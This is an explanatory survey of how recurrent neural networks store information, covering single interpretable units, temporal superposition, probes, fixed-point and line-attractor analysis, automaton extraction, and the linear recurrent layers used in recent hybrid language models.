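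Radford and colleagues take this to mean that the unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. But other units could hold copies of that information, and ruling this out would require testing the other 4,095 units on their own. Copies might also explain why removing the unit had ambiguous effects in a later study.

The researchers also had the network write reviews while they held the unit at 1 or −1. The reviews were positive at 1 and negative at −1, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences. The unit therefore influences what the network writes, even if the network does not depend on it alone. The unit's value follows the sentiment of the current passage, so its value at the end of a long review may mostly reflect the last few sentences.

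### Two units for grammatical number

In "the boy near the cars greets", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) examines how an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia, tracks the subject's number. The researchers set each unit to zero in turn and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, a test that guessing would pass 50% of the time.

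Only two units, 776 and 988, consistently brought accuracy close to chance on the difficult sentences when removed:

| Example | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boys greet | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
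| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | little change | 54.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | little change |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy on a set of natural sentences from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect, so the researchers would have missed unit 988 if they had tested only natural sentences.

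When a singular subject appears, unit 988's forget gate clears the old content and its input gate opens to store the new value. The input gate then closes and the forget gate stays near 1, so "cars" cannot overwrite the value. The output gate opens when the network has to predict the verb. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

The number units also need a signal that the verb has not yet arrived. To find it, the researchers used the network's units to predict how deeply nested each word was in the sentence's grammatical structure, then examined the units that contributed most to the prediction. The activation of one of them, unit 1150, rises between the subject and its verb, even when another verb comes between them, and drops right after the subject's verb. Unit 1150 has exceptionally strong positive weights to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative weights to their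 input gates. While it is active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their stored value and not update it when new nouns appear.

This explanation is better supported than those of the quotation and sentiment units because it draws on ablations and weights as well as naming the units. The role of unit 1150 is less certain. Removing it alone did not reduce accuracy to chance, although removing the whole group of syntax-related units lowered it substantially. Other units probably help control the gates.

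The network does not need units 776 and 988 for simple sentences, because other units also carry grammatical number over short distances. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these, which hold the number of the most recent noun.

### Memories that stay and memories that move

Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, looked for memory in smaller networks without deciding in advance what a memory unit should look like. They trained simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 recurrent units on two tasks. In one, the network received three bits at different times and output them after a delay. In the other, it was shown a moving block and later output the block's size, direction and brightness.

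Their method splits the units into a set R and the remaining units, and measures how much information R relays from the input to the output:

I_R = H(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y_0)

The information relayed by a set of units R is the information that the inputs, the outputs and the units in R share, but that the remaining units (Y_0) do not have. The algorithm starts with all 12 units in R and repeatedly removes the one whose removal reduces this information the least. The last units left are the most important. One drawback is that if two units hold identical copies of a bit and only one of them is in R, the bit does not count as relayed.

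Setting the selected units to zero harmed the property they were supposed to carry more than the other properties, so the method found units that the networks use. But each property was usually spread over several units, and many units carried more than one property. Hintze and colleagues give an example of how one unit could carry two properties: it might be negative for dark blocks and positive for bright ones, with a value near 0.2 or −0.2 for small blocks and near 1 or −1 for large ones.

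In GRUs and LSTMs, the information settled in particular units after about three steps and stayed there. In simple RNNs trained with a fixed delay, it moved from unit to unit at each step. Hintze and colleagues suggest that this drift is part of why simple RNNs perform poorly on long delays. However, every network in the study reached at least 98% accuracy, so the information moved without getting lost. In simple RNNs trained with delays that varied from one to five steps, the information mostly stayed in place.

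The training task probably explains the difference. If the network may have to answer at any of five steps, the same output weights must read the information at each of them, so it helps to keep the information in one place. With a fixed delay, the information only has to be in the right place at one step, and its movement can track how much time has passed.

### Storing what happened and how long ago

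A recurrent network has to store whether a quotation is open to predict a closing quotation mark, and whether the subject is plural to predict a verb ending. It doesn't have to store how many steps ago the quotation opened or the subject appeared, so one unit can hold the information unchanged. Many other tasks depend on timing, and for those the hidden state has to represent both what happened and when.

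Suppose a network receives d features at each step and has to reproduce them τ steps later. At any moment, it needs the current features and those from the previous τ steps. Shi and colleagues point out that this makes d(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age, or 20 for five features and a delay of three steps. If the hidden state has fewer than 20 dimensions, the network has to give some combinations overlapping directions or drop them.

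Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, call this overlap between ages temporal superposition, to distinguish it from superposition of features present at the same time. They trained small networks on this delay task:

h_t = W φ(h_(t−1)) + U x_t
y_t = φ(v · h_t)

The target for y_t is x_(t−τ). The researchers compared networks with no nonlinearity, networks with ReLU only at the output, and networks with ReLU in both places. If the recurrence is linear, the hidden state is a sum over all past inputs:

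h_t = U x_t + WU x_(t−1) + W²U x_(t−2) + …

An input of age s therefore has the direction WˢU, and the same input has a different direction at every age.

### How linear and ReLU networks forget

A small hand-made network shows the difference. It has two hidden units and a delay of two steps. At each step, W rotates the hidden state by 90° and shrinks it to 80% of its length. The output is the first unit's value multiplied by −1.56, which gives exactly 1 for an input of 1 when it is due. The table follows a single input of 1:

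| Age in steps | Hidden state | Linear output | Output with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | −1.56 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 0.80) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (due) | (−0.64, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, −0.51) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.41, 0) | −0.64 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.33) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | (−0.26, 0) | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharma and colleagues derive the expected loss. If inputs are so rare that two are seldom in memory together, it is proportional to

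(1 − y_τ)² + Σ_(s≠τ) y_s²

where y_s is the output caused by an input of 1 at age s. The second term penalises outputs at the wrong time, which the paper calls projection interference. In the example, the expression comes to 3.1 with the linear output and 0.20 with ReLU. A network that always outputs zero would score 1, so this arrangement is worse than useless without ReLU and good with it.

ReLU helps because it sets negative outputs to zero, so directions that give a negative output cause no projection interference. A network can store inputs in those directions until they are due. This works less well when inputs are frequent. If the example network receives an input of 1 both now and two steps ago, the output is −1.56 + 1 = −0.56. ReLU sets this to zero, so the network fails to output the input that is due. Sharma and colleagues call such combined effects composition interference.

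They found a corresponding switch in networks with linear recurrence and a ReLU output. When inputs were frequent, the directions from the newest input to the one due for output spanned about 90°. As inputs became rarer, the span jumped to about 270°, which included the whole interference-free half of the plane.

In the hand-made network, the input still produces an output of 0.41 four steps after the output was due. In the trained linear networks, old inputs also spiral gradually towards zero, which the paper calls smooth forgetting. A two-dimensional linear network must forget this way if the delay is two steps or more, because any input it can erase completely is gone by age 2.

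Networks with ReLU in the recurrence can forget an input at once, which the paper calls sharp forgetting. When the input is no longer needed, they move it to a region where both hidden values are negative, such as (−0.3, −0.5). ReLU turns these values into (0, 0) at the next step, so nothing remains to interfere later.

### The number of features that fit

Sharma and colleagues next gave networks with ReLU in both places five input features of decreasing importance, still with only two hidden units. The longer the delay, the fewer features the networks kept:

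| Delay | Combinations needed for all five features | Features kept | Combinations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 1 | 6 |

With no delay, the five features formed the same pentagon as in the toy model without time. With longer delays, the networks dropped the less important features entirely, because holding a feature for only part of the delay does not reduce the loss. At a delay of three, a second feature would have raised the number of combinations from four to eight.

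These counts come from selected solutions. According to Shi and colleagues, only about 8% to 54% of the trained networks, depending on the experiment, had the arrangements the paper analyses. In a larger test with 75 features, 100 hidden units and a delay of two steps (225 combinations), the best networks used the interference-free region as predicted. The theory assumes that inputs are rare and independent of one another, which is not true of words in a sentence.

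Still, the result helps explain why units such as 776 and 988 are unusual. When a few units have to store many combinations of feature and age, each unit helps store several of them, so its activation has no single meaning.

### Codes that change with age

Probes can fail when a network's code for an input changes with the input's age. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the hand-made network to tell inputs of 1 from inputs of −1 as soon as they arrive. The probe learns to use the sign of the first hidden unit. One step later, that unit is zero for both inputs, so the probe does no better than chance. After another step, the unit's sign has flipped and the probe is wrong every time, even though the network has kept the information throughout.

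Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024), in *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models of working memory*, found a similar effect in larger networks. A CNN processed pictures of objects one at a time and passed them to a simple RNN, GRU or LSTM with 256 or 512 units. The task was to determine whether the current object had the same location, category or identity as the object shown one, two or three pictures earlier.

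Probes trained at the step when an object appeared did poorly at later steps. In networks trained on several of the object properties, the probes' accuracy partly recovered at the step when the comparison required that object. A probe trained at the step when one object appeared worked almost as well when the others appeared, so the code depended on how long ago an object had appeared, not on its place in the sequence.

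The researchers then calculated the rotation that best turned the probes for one step into the probes for the next, and the rotated probes were highly accurate. A rotation calculated for one object also worked for another object of the same age, but not for the same object one step later. So, at least in this task, someone who knows a memory's age can rotate a probe to read it.

Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, suggest one reason for such changes. They trained a 100-unit network to remember the orientations of two lines shown one after the other. Both lines entered through the same input weights, so the second could easily have overwritten the first.

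During the first delay, the input weights matched the preferences of the units that stored the first line. After the second line appeared, many units changed their preferences. The preferences of the units that now held the first line no longer matched the input weights, while those of the units holding the second line did. This change protected the first memory from interference by new input, and the two orientations were in nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space. A label such as "prefers a first line at 30°" could be right for a unit during the first delay and wrong during the second.

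*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025) reports that, in a similar task with a sequence of items, the network stretches and compresses its representation over time to retrieve different memories at different moments. The paper also proves that if the possible inputs vary in m ways, the hidden states lie on a surface with at most m + 1 dimensions, including one for time. For two remembered orientations, that is at most three dimensions, however many units the network has. The surface may be curved, though, so a linear probe may still have trouble with it.

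A probe can also fail because the network no longer holds the information. Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe on all units except 776 and 988 to read whether the subject was singular or plural when it appeared. In sentences where the next noun differed in number, the probe's predictions reversed around that noun. The short-range units had replaced the subject's number with the new noun's, using the same code. A failed probe alone does not show whether the memory has moved or disappeared, so a researcher has to train a new probe at the later step.

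### Storage by magnitude

Every memory described so far has had a direction at each moment, even if that direction changed as the memory aged. Csordás and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found an exception in GRUs that read a sequence of symbols and then had to repeat it. They first expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of directions. Networks with 128, 512 and 1,024 hidden units worked this way, but networks with 48 or 64 units distinguished the positions by magnitude.

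A simplified version needs only two hidden units and two symbols. Symbol A has the direction (1, 0) and symbol B the direction (0, 1). The network adds the first symbol at full strength and the second at one-tenth of it:

| Sequence | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

The first symbol is easy to read, because the first unit is above 0.5 only if that symbol is A. The second symbol is harder. All four states lie on a straight line in the order shown, and the second symbol alternates between A and B along it, so no weighted sum with a single threshold can separate its two values. To read the second symbol, one has to identify the first, subtract its contribution and look at what is left. Csordás and colleagues compare this arrangement to the layers of an onion.

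The usual tools would give a misleading picture of such a network. A linear probe would fail on the second symbol, although the state contains it. Removing the direction (1, 0) would delete A from both positions. A sparse autoencoder could reconstruct all four states perfectly with one feature for A and one for B, but the sizes of the activations would encode the order of the symbols, so someone who labelled the features "contains A" and "contains B" would see no difference between "A, B" and "B, A".

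The finding contradicts the strong claim that networks represent every feature as a direction, but not the weaker claim that they represent many features this way. The larger GRUs used separate directions, although Csordás and colleagues note that these GRUs' states were also compatible with the onion mechanism. Lack of space may therefore cause a network to store memories by magnitude. Sharma and colleagues' networks were also short of space but used overlapping directions, so the training task or the GRU's gates may matter too. Csordás and colleagues point out that causal tests of neural networks typically intervene only on linear representations, and so could miss a memory stored by magnitude.

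## How the hidden state moves as a sequence is read

Probes and ablations usually examine the hidden state at one step, but one can instead study how the state moves between steps. The state of a network with n hidden units is a point in n-dimensional space. Each input moves the point, so it follows a path as the network reads a sentence. A rule that repeatedly moves a point is called a dynamical system. The mathematics of such systems describes all the units together, so it can work even when no single unit has a clear meaning.

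### Finding where the state stops

The main landmarks in this space are fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged while the input is held constant. If F is the update, a fixed point h* satisfies F(h*, x) = h*. Running the network on a constant input until it settles finds only the stable fixed points, which attract nearby states. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, describe a search that also finds unstable ones. For a network that updates in steps, it minimizes half the squared speed of the state:

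q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

Gradient descent changes h while keeping the weights fixed, much as feature visualisation changes an image. The search runs many times, each time starting from a state that the network visited while doing its task. A state with q = 0 is a fixed point, and one with a very small q is a slow point, which acts like a fixed point if the sequence is short enough.

Close to either kind of point, the Jacobian J approximates the update:

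h_t − h* ≈ J(h_(t−1) − h*)

Some directions, called eigenvectors, keep their orientation when multiplied by J and only change in length. The factor by which they change is the eigenvalue, λ. It shows what happens to a small displacement from the fixed point:

| Eigenvalue | Effect on a displacement | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays | Memory |
| Between 0 and 1 | It fades | Forgetting |
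| Above 1 | It grows | Leaving one state for another |
| A pair of complex numbers | It rotates | Rhythm or timing |

For example, the hand-made delay network that rotated its state by 90° and shrank it to 80% at each step has the eigenvalues 0.8i and −0.8i. The time constant τ = 1/|ln|λ|| gives the number of steps after which a fading displacement has shrunk to 37%. It is 1.4 steps for λ = 0.5 and about 1,000 for λ = 0.999. (Sussillo and Barak's own networks run in continuous time, where an eigenvalue of 0 means memory.)

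### A line attractor with two units

Suppose a network without a nonlinearity has two hidden units, a and b. It reads a review in which each word has a value x of 1 (positive), −1 (negative) or 0 (neutral):

a_t = a_(t−1) + 0.5b_(t−1)
b_t = 0.5b_(t−1) + x_t

The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. On neutral words, q = 0.25b², which is zero whenever b is zero, whatever the value of a. The fixed points therefore form a line. The eigenvalue of 0.5 brings the state onto the line, and the eigenvalue of 1 keeps it where it arrives. This is a line attractor, and it can store a running total:

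| Word | x | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| food | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| lovely | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
| staff | 0 | 1.375 | 0.625 | 2 |
| slow | −1 | 1.688 | −0.688 | 1 |
| service | 0 | 1.344 | −0.344 | 1 |

If only neutral words follow, the state approaches (1, 0), so unit a ends up holding the total. Until then, unit a alone is misleading, because it rises at "slow" while it is still adding the effect of "lovely". The sum a + b gives the correct total at every step.

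The analysis finds this sum from J. For λ = 1, the left eigenvector (1, 1) shows how much of each input the network keeps, and the right eigenvector (1, 0) shows the direction in which it stores the result.

### Switches and slow points

Sussillo and Barak tested their method on networks trained for simple tasks. One had 1,000 units and three inputs that occasionally sent a pulse of 1 or −1. Each of its three outputs had to hold the sign of the last pulse on the matching input, which makes eight possible memories. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Most of the others were saddle points that repelled the state along one direction and attracted it along all the others.

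The saddles are the tipping points between memories. As the researchers increased the strength of a pulse from zero, the state came closer and closer to a saddle and finally crossed to the other memory. They could not identify a role for two of the fixed points, which each had four unstable directions.

Another network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to store two continuous values. Its slow points formed a two-dimensional surface with only two true fixed points. States moved along this surface, but so slowly that the drift hardly mattered during a trial of about 30 seconds.

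*Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues, 2025) examines how such surfaces form. The researchers trained a 40-unit network to add two numbers shown at different times. Accuracy hardly improved for 120 passes through the training data. Then the slow points rearranged within a few passes, and accuracy jumped. In a simpler type of network, where the researchers could calculate the movement exactly, the memory was only an approximate line attractor. They warn that the numerical search alone cannot fully distinguish slow points from fixed points, so a "line of fixed points" found this way may be a line of slow drift.

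### Counting words in reviews

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. Plots of an LSTM's individual activations over time looked impossible to interpret, but the state as a whole moved in a simple way, with two or three directions accounting for about 90% of the variance in its position, far more than in an untrained network.

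The search found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they lay along a curve nearly aligned with the output weights. Positive words pushed the state one way along the curve, negative words the other way, and neutral words had little effect. When the researchers started the network from states it had visited and gave it no input, the hidden state almost stopped moving within a few steps.

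At a typical fixed point, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two had time constants of about 100. After about 175 words, the length of an average Yelp review, 84% of the first word's effect would remain along the slowest direction and about 17% along each of the next two. Effects along most other directions decay much faster.

The researchers conclude that the networks mainly count positive and negative words. If so, they should do about as well as a classifier that sees only which words a review contains and ignores their order. The test accuracies fit this:

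| Reviews | Word-count classifier | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.37% | 92.96% | 95.84% | 95.05% |
| IMDB | 88.53% | 87.08% | 86.86% | 86.93% |
| Stanford | 79.74% | 78.09% | 80.25% | 80.09% |

The GRU and LSTM have a clear advantage only on Yelp. The researchers suspect the advantage comes from phrases such as "not bad", which the line attractor does not explain.

They found similar line attractors in four architectures (the three above and a simpler gated network) on all three sets of reviews. One exception was a simple RNN trained on Yelp reviews, whose state had an unstable oscillation.

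The linear approximation is accurate to within about 10% for one step, but the errors accumulate. A linearized copy of the LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the copy fails because of the approximation, not because the task needs complicated computation. The line attractor explains what the network mostly does, but not precisely enough to replace the network.

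### Extracting a finite automaton

When the input consists of symbols and the output is yes or no, researchers can try to describe the whole network as a finite automaton. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, each labeled "accept" or "reject", and a rule that gives the next state for each symbol. The quotation-tracking cell is close to an automaton with two states, "open" and "closed".

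To extract an automaton, researchers group hidden states that behave alike. Two states belong together if the network would give the same answers from both after every possible continuation. Nobody can test every continuation, so early methods grouped states by their position in the state space. One method divides each unit's range into equal intervals. With only two intervals per unit, a network with 50 units has about 10¹⁵ groups. Other methods cluster the states, but the researcher has to choose the number of clusters in advance.

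Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead let the grouping become finer only where necessary:

1. A standard algorithm called L* runs the network on chosen strings and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
2. A second, rougher automaton comes from grouping the hidden states, which all start in the same group.
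3. The program looks for a string on which the two automata disagree and runs the network on it.
4. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* revises it. If the grouping was wrong, the program splits a group in two.

The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Agreement does not prove that either automaton matches the network, but every error the program reports is real, because the network has processed the string involved.

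The method worked well on simple languages. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs to imitate randomly generated automata, and in 36 cases the extraction recovered exactly the language the network was trained on.

The extraction also exposed errors that ordinary tests had missed. One LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which have no @ sign. Random sampling found no new errors in 400 seconds. The test strings came from the same generator as the training strings, so they could not reveal errors on kinds of strings that were missing from both sets.

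The extraction from the email network never finished. After 178 seconds, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Only the list of errors was useful. For a GRU trained on balanced parentheses, the automaton itself was informative. It agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings and handled parentheses nested up to eight deep, but its rules were slightly wrong. The network also accepted an unbalanced string, although it had made no mistakes in training.

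### How states merge during training

A network trained on short sequences sometimes works on much longer ones, although training never rewarded this. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied how this happens in the streaming parity task, where the network reads 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The task needs only two states, and each 1 switches between them, as a quotation mark does in the quotation-tracking cell.

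The researchers trained a simple RNN with 100 ReLU units on all sequences of up to ten digits. After every pass through the data, they extracted an automaton by treating hidden states that were very close together as identical. At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a tree with a separate state for each sequence, which means the network had memorized the training data. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once the automaton had become finite, the network was accurate at every length tested, up to 10,000 digits.

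States can merge because the output changes smoothly with the hidden state. The sequences 00 and 11 both contain an even number of ones, so they need the same output now and after any continuation. If the network is already right about 00, moving the state for 11 closer to the state for 00 also improves the output for 11. Van Rossem and Saxe derive an approximate condition for two such states to merge:

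C < N · G^(n−m)

Here m is the length of the shorter sequence, N is the number of continuations in the training data, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G is the average factor by which the untrained network shrinks the distance between two states at each step, and C depends on the architecture. With G = 0.5 and n = 0, the right-hand side is 8N for three-digit sequences and 256N for eight-digit sequences. The states of longer sequences therefore merge more easily for the same N.

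The experiments are consistent with this. All 103,460 pairs that merged required the same outputs after every continuation. Networks that started with large weights or had too few training examples kept the tree and did no better than chance on sequences of 100 digits. States for short sequences often stayed separate, so the final automaton had more states than necessary. A standard procedure for removing redundant states reduced it to the expected two states.

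The claim that the network generalizes to any length depends on treating nearby states as identical. Small differences between them could grow over a very long sequence, although the test on 10,000 digits showed no sign of this. Before comparing two networks, researchers also need to remove redundant states, since different automata can do the same computation.

### Discrete jumps from continuous movement

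A hidden Markov model (HMM) also has a limited number of states, but it moves between them at random. For example, it might have a 95% chance of staying in its current state at each step and a 5% chance of switching. Each state has its own probabilities for the possible outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained simple RNNs to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as those from an HMM.

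Torre and colleagues found only one fixed point in such a network, and the hidden state returned to it when they removed the noise. The network did not have a separate stable fixed point for each state of the HMM, as the pulse-task network had for each of its eight memories. With noise, the hidden state moved around a closed loop. It moved slowly through some regions, each of which favoured a different output, and quickly between them. The output therefore looks as if the network were jumping between discrete states.

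The researchers repeated runs from the same starting state with different noise. In the slow regions the paths spread out, and only some crossed to the other side. Once a crossing had begun, the noise made little difference. In a two-state network, they traced the crossings to two groups of three units, which they call kick neurons. Larger groups of units accumulate the noise and push the kick neurons towards their ReLU thresholds. Once active, the kick neurons start a crossing.

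Silencing the kick neurons trapped the state in one slow region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the other. Changing unrelated units did not stop the crossings. The researchers had found these few neurons by studying how the whole state moved, and the ablations confirmed that the neurons had a clear role.

Internally, though, the network circles with a fairly regular rhythm, while the HMM is equally likely to switch at every step. Similar output statistics are therefore weak evidence for similar internal states.

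### Changing inputs, small components and different solutions

Fixed points describe a network whose input stays constant, but a real input changes at every step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the input to zero in their search for fixed points, and Sussillo and Barak left changing inputs to future work. In the quotation cell, the result depends on which input is held constant. While ordinary characters arrive, every cell state between −1 and 1 is a slow point. If quotation marks arrive at every step, the only fixed point is zero, and it is unstable, so the state flips between about 1 and −1. Neither result alone explains how the cell reads a sentence. Torre and colleagues had the same difficulty, since the fixed point they found without noise is little help in understanding the loop that appears with noise.

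Plots of the state can also hide small components that matter. Even if two or three directions account for 90% of the variance, the remaining 10% may be essential for some inputs. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines a GRU trained on artificial reviews in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the meaning of the next four. The network had a line attractor like those in the earlier study. It also had directions along which activity faded over a few steps, which the paper links to the effects of the two words. A plot of the line attractor alone would omit these directions, so it would not show how the network distinguishes "not bad" from "bad".

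Networks can solve the same task in different ways. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, including the one with three pulse inputs. The positions of the hidden states differed systematically between architectures. By one common measure of similarity, a trained network could resemble an untrained one more than a trained one with a different activation function.

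The arrangement of the fixed points and the connections between them varied much less. However, the comparison required networks to have the same number of fixed points, and for the pulse task the researchers discarded the networks with a different number, which were fewer than 10% of the total. Discarding them makes the agreement look somewhat stronger than it was.

Networks with similar fixed points can also store information in different ways. In a task of adding up a noisy signal, simple RNNs stored the total along a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while GRUs and LSTMs spread it over many directions with eigenvalues near 1. Removing one of these directions should therefore damage a simple RNN more than a GRU or LSTM.

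On other tasks, even the fixed points vary between networks. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, studied networks that sort requests by purpose, such as playing music or booking a restaurant. The final hidden states for requests with different purposes lay in separate regions of the state space, aligned with the output weights for each class. But the number and type of fixed points depended on the kind of recurrent cell and on the network's settings, so a map of one network's fixed points may not apply to another trained on the same task.

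## Recurrent layers in current language models

The recurrent networks in the experiments so far have at most a few thousand hidden units. Transformers overtook LSTMs in machine translation in 2017 and soon replaced them in nearly all language models. Several of the largest open models of 2025 and 2026 use recurrent layers again, but these layers update their hidden state linearly from one step to the next.

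### Why recurrence disappeared and returned

An LSTM's gates take the previous hidden state as input, so the network has to process one word before starting the next. A training text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in a row, however many processors are available. A transformer layer processes all the words of a training text at once.

Transformers also have direct access to earlier text. For each token (a word or part of a word), an attention layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current query with every earlier key and outputs an average of the values, weighted towards the best matches. This lets it retrieve a name from 1,000 tokens ago in one step, while an LSTM has to preserve the name through 1,000 updates.

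The drawback is that the model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, compare the memory that one layer needs after about 32,000 tokens:

| Type of layer | Memory |
|---|---|
| Attention with 32 sets of keys and values | 512 MiB |
| Attention with 8 sets | 128 MiB |
| Attention with 8 sets, limited to the last 4,096 tokens | 16 MiB |
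| Recurrent layer (Gated DeltaNet) | 1.05 MiB |

With twice as much text, the first two figures double and the other two stay the same.

### A recurrence that runs in parallel

The newer recurrent layers use the update

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

The matrices A_t and B_t may depend on the current input x_t but not on the previous state. The nonlinear functions come between layers, and no tanh or ReLU acts on the state between steps.

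This makes it possible to combine steps before knowing the state they start from. Writing b_t for B_t x_t, two steps in a row are equivalent to a single step of the same form:

h_2 = (A_2 A_1) h_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)

Suppose A is always 0.5 and the inputs are 4, 2, 1 and 3. The first two steps combine into 0.25h + 4 and the last two into 0.25h + 3.5, and two processors can compute these at the same time. Combining the results gives 0.0625h + 4.5, so a network that starts at zero ends at 4.5. With 1,024 steps, ten rounds of pairing give the final state, and an algorithm called a parallel scan finds all the intermediate states in a similar way. If each step included a tanh, the combined expression would grow longer with every step.

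Linearity also makes the state easier to inspect, because the state is a sum of contributions from past inputs, as in the small linear networks described earlier. Here, however, A_t depends on the text, so the size of each contribution does too.

### How the designs set A_t

Multiplying large matrices at every step would be slow, so each design restricts A_t to a cheap form. The state is usually a matrix that stores values under keys, and a query reads it. In the table, I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and diag(…) is again a diagonal matrix:

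| Layer | A_t | Effect on the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | diag(exp(−Δ_t ⊙ exp(w))) | Each entry fades at its own rate |
| mLSTM, part of xLSTM | f_t I | Everything fades at one rate, as with a single LSTM forget gate |
| DeltaNet | I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ | Erases what is stored under the current key |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) | Erases, and fades everything at one rate |
| Kimi Delta Attention | (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) diag(α_t) | Erases, and fades each key dimension at its own rate |
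| RWKV-7 | diag(w_t) − (a_t ⊙ κ_t) κ_tᵀ | Erases by a separate amount in each dimension, and fades each at its own rate |

Mamba computes Δ_t from the current token, and Δ_t is always positive, so every entry of A_t lies between 0 and 1. One of xLSTM's two kinds of layer, the sLSTM, keeps a nonlinear recurrence like the original LSTM's, so it must process tokens one at a time.

The last four designs use the delta rule, which *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains for Kimi Delta Attention. The layer looks up the value already stored under the new token's key, compares it with the new value and writes the difference into the state. Suppose the state holds 5 under some key and a token arrives with the same key and the value 7. Adding the new value to the old one would give 12. The delta rule adds only the difference of 2, which gives 7. If β_t is 0.5, it adds half the difference,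 which gives 6.

This works without interference when different keys are at right angles to one another. Each recurrent head in Olmo Hybrid has 96-dimensional keys, so at most 96 keys can meet that condition. In a longer text, the stored items interfere with one another, as features do in superposition, so a purely recurrent model has trouble copying or recalling exact details.

### Models that mix recurrence with attention

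Most designers therefore keep some attention layers for exact recall:

| Model | Date | Parameters | Recurrent layer | Recurrent to attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 2025 | 80 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30 billion | Mamba-2 | Only a few attention layers |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 45 to 15 |
| Olmo Hybrid | April 2026 | 7 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |
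| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Kimi Delta Attention | 69 to 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 125 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |
| AliceAI-Foundation | November 2026 | 80 billion | Kimi Delta Attention | 3 to 1 |

The layer counts for Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 come from their model cards. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes the Mamba-2 design, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a version with 550 billion parameters.

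Olmo Hybrid provides the best evidence that recurrence itself helps, because it closely matches an existing transformer, Olmo 3. It uses recurrent layers in place of the three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers whose attention covers only the last 4,096 tokens. The hybrid reached the same accuracy as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. After the first training stage, it was better at mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but worse at code (17.1 against 19.6). After a second stage it led in every main category, but that stage used a different selection of data from Olmo 3's, so recurrence may not explain the whole improvement.

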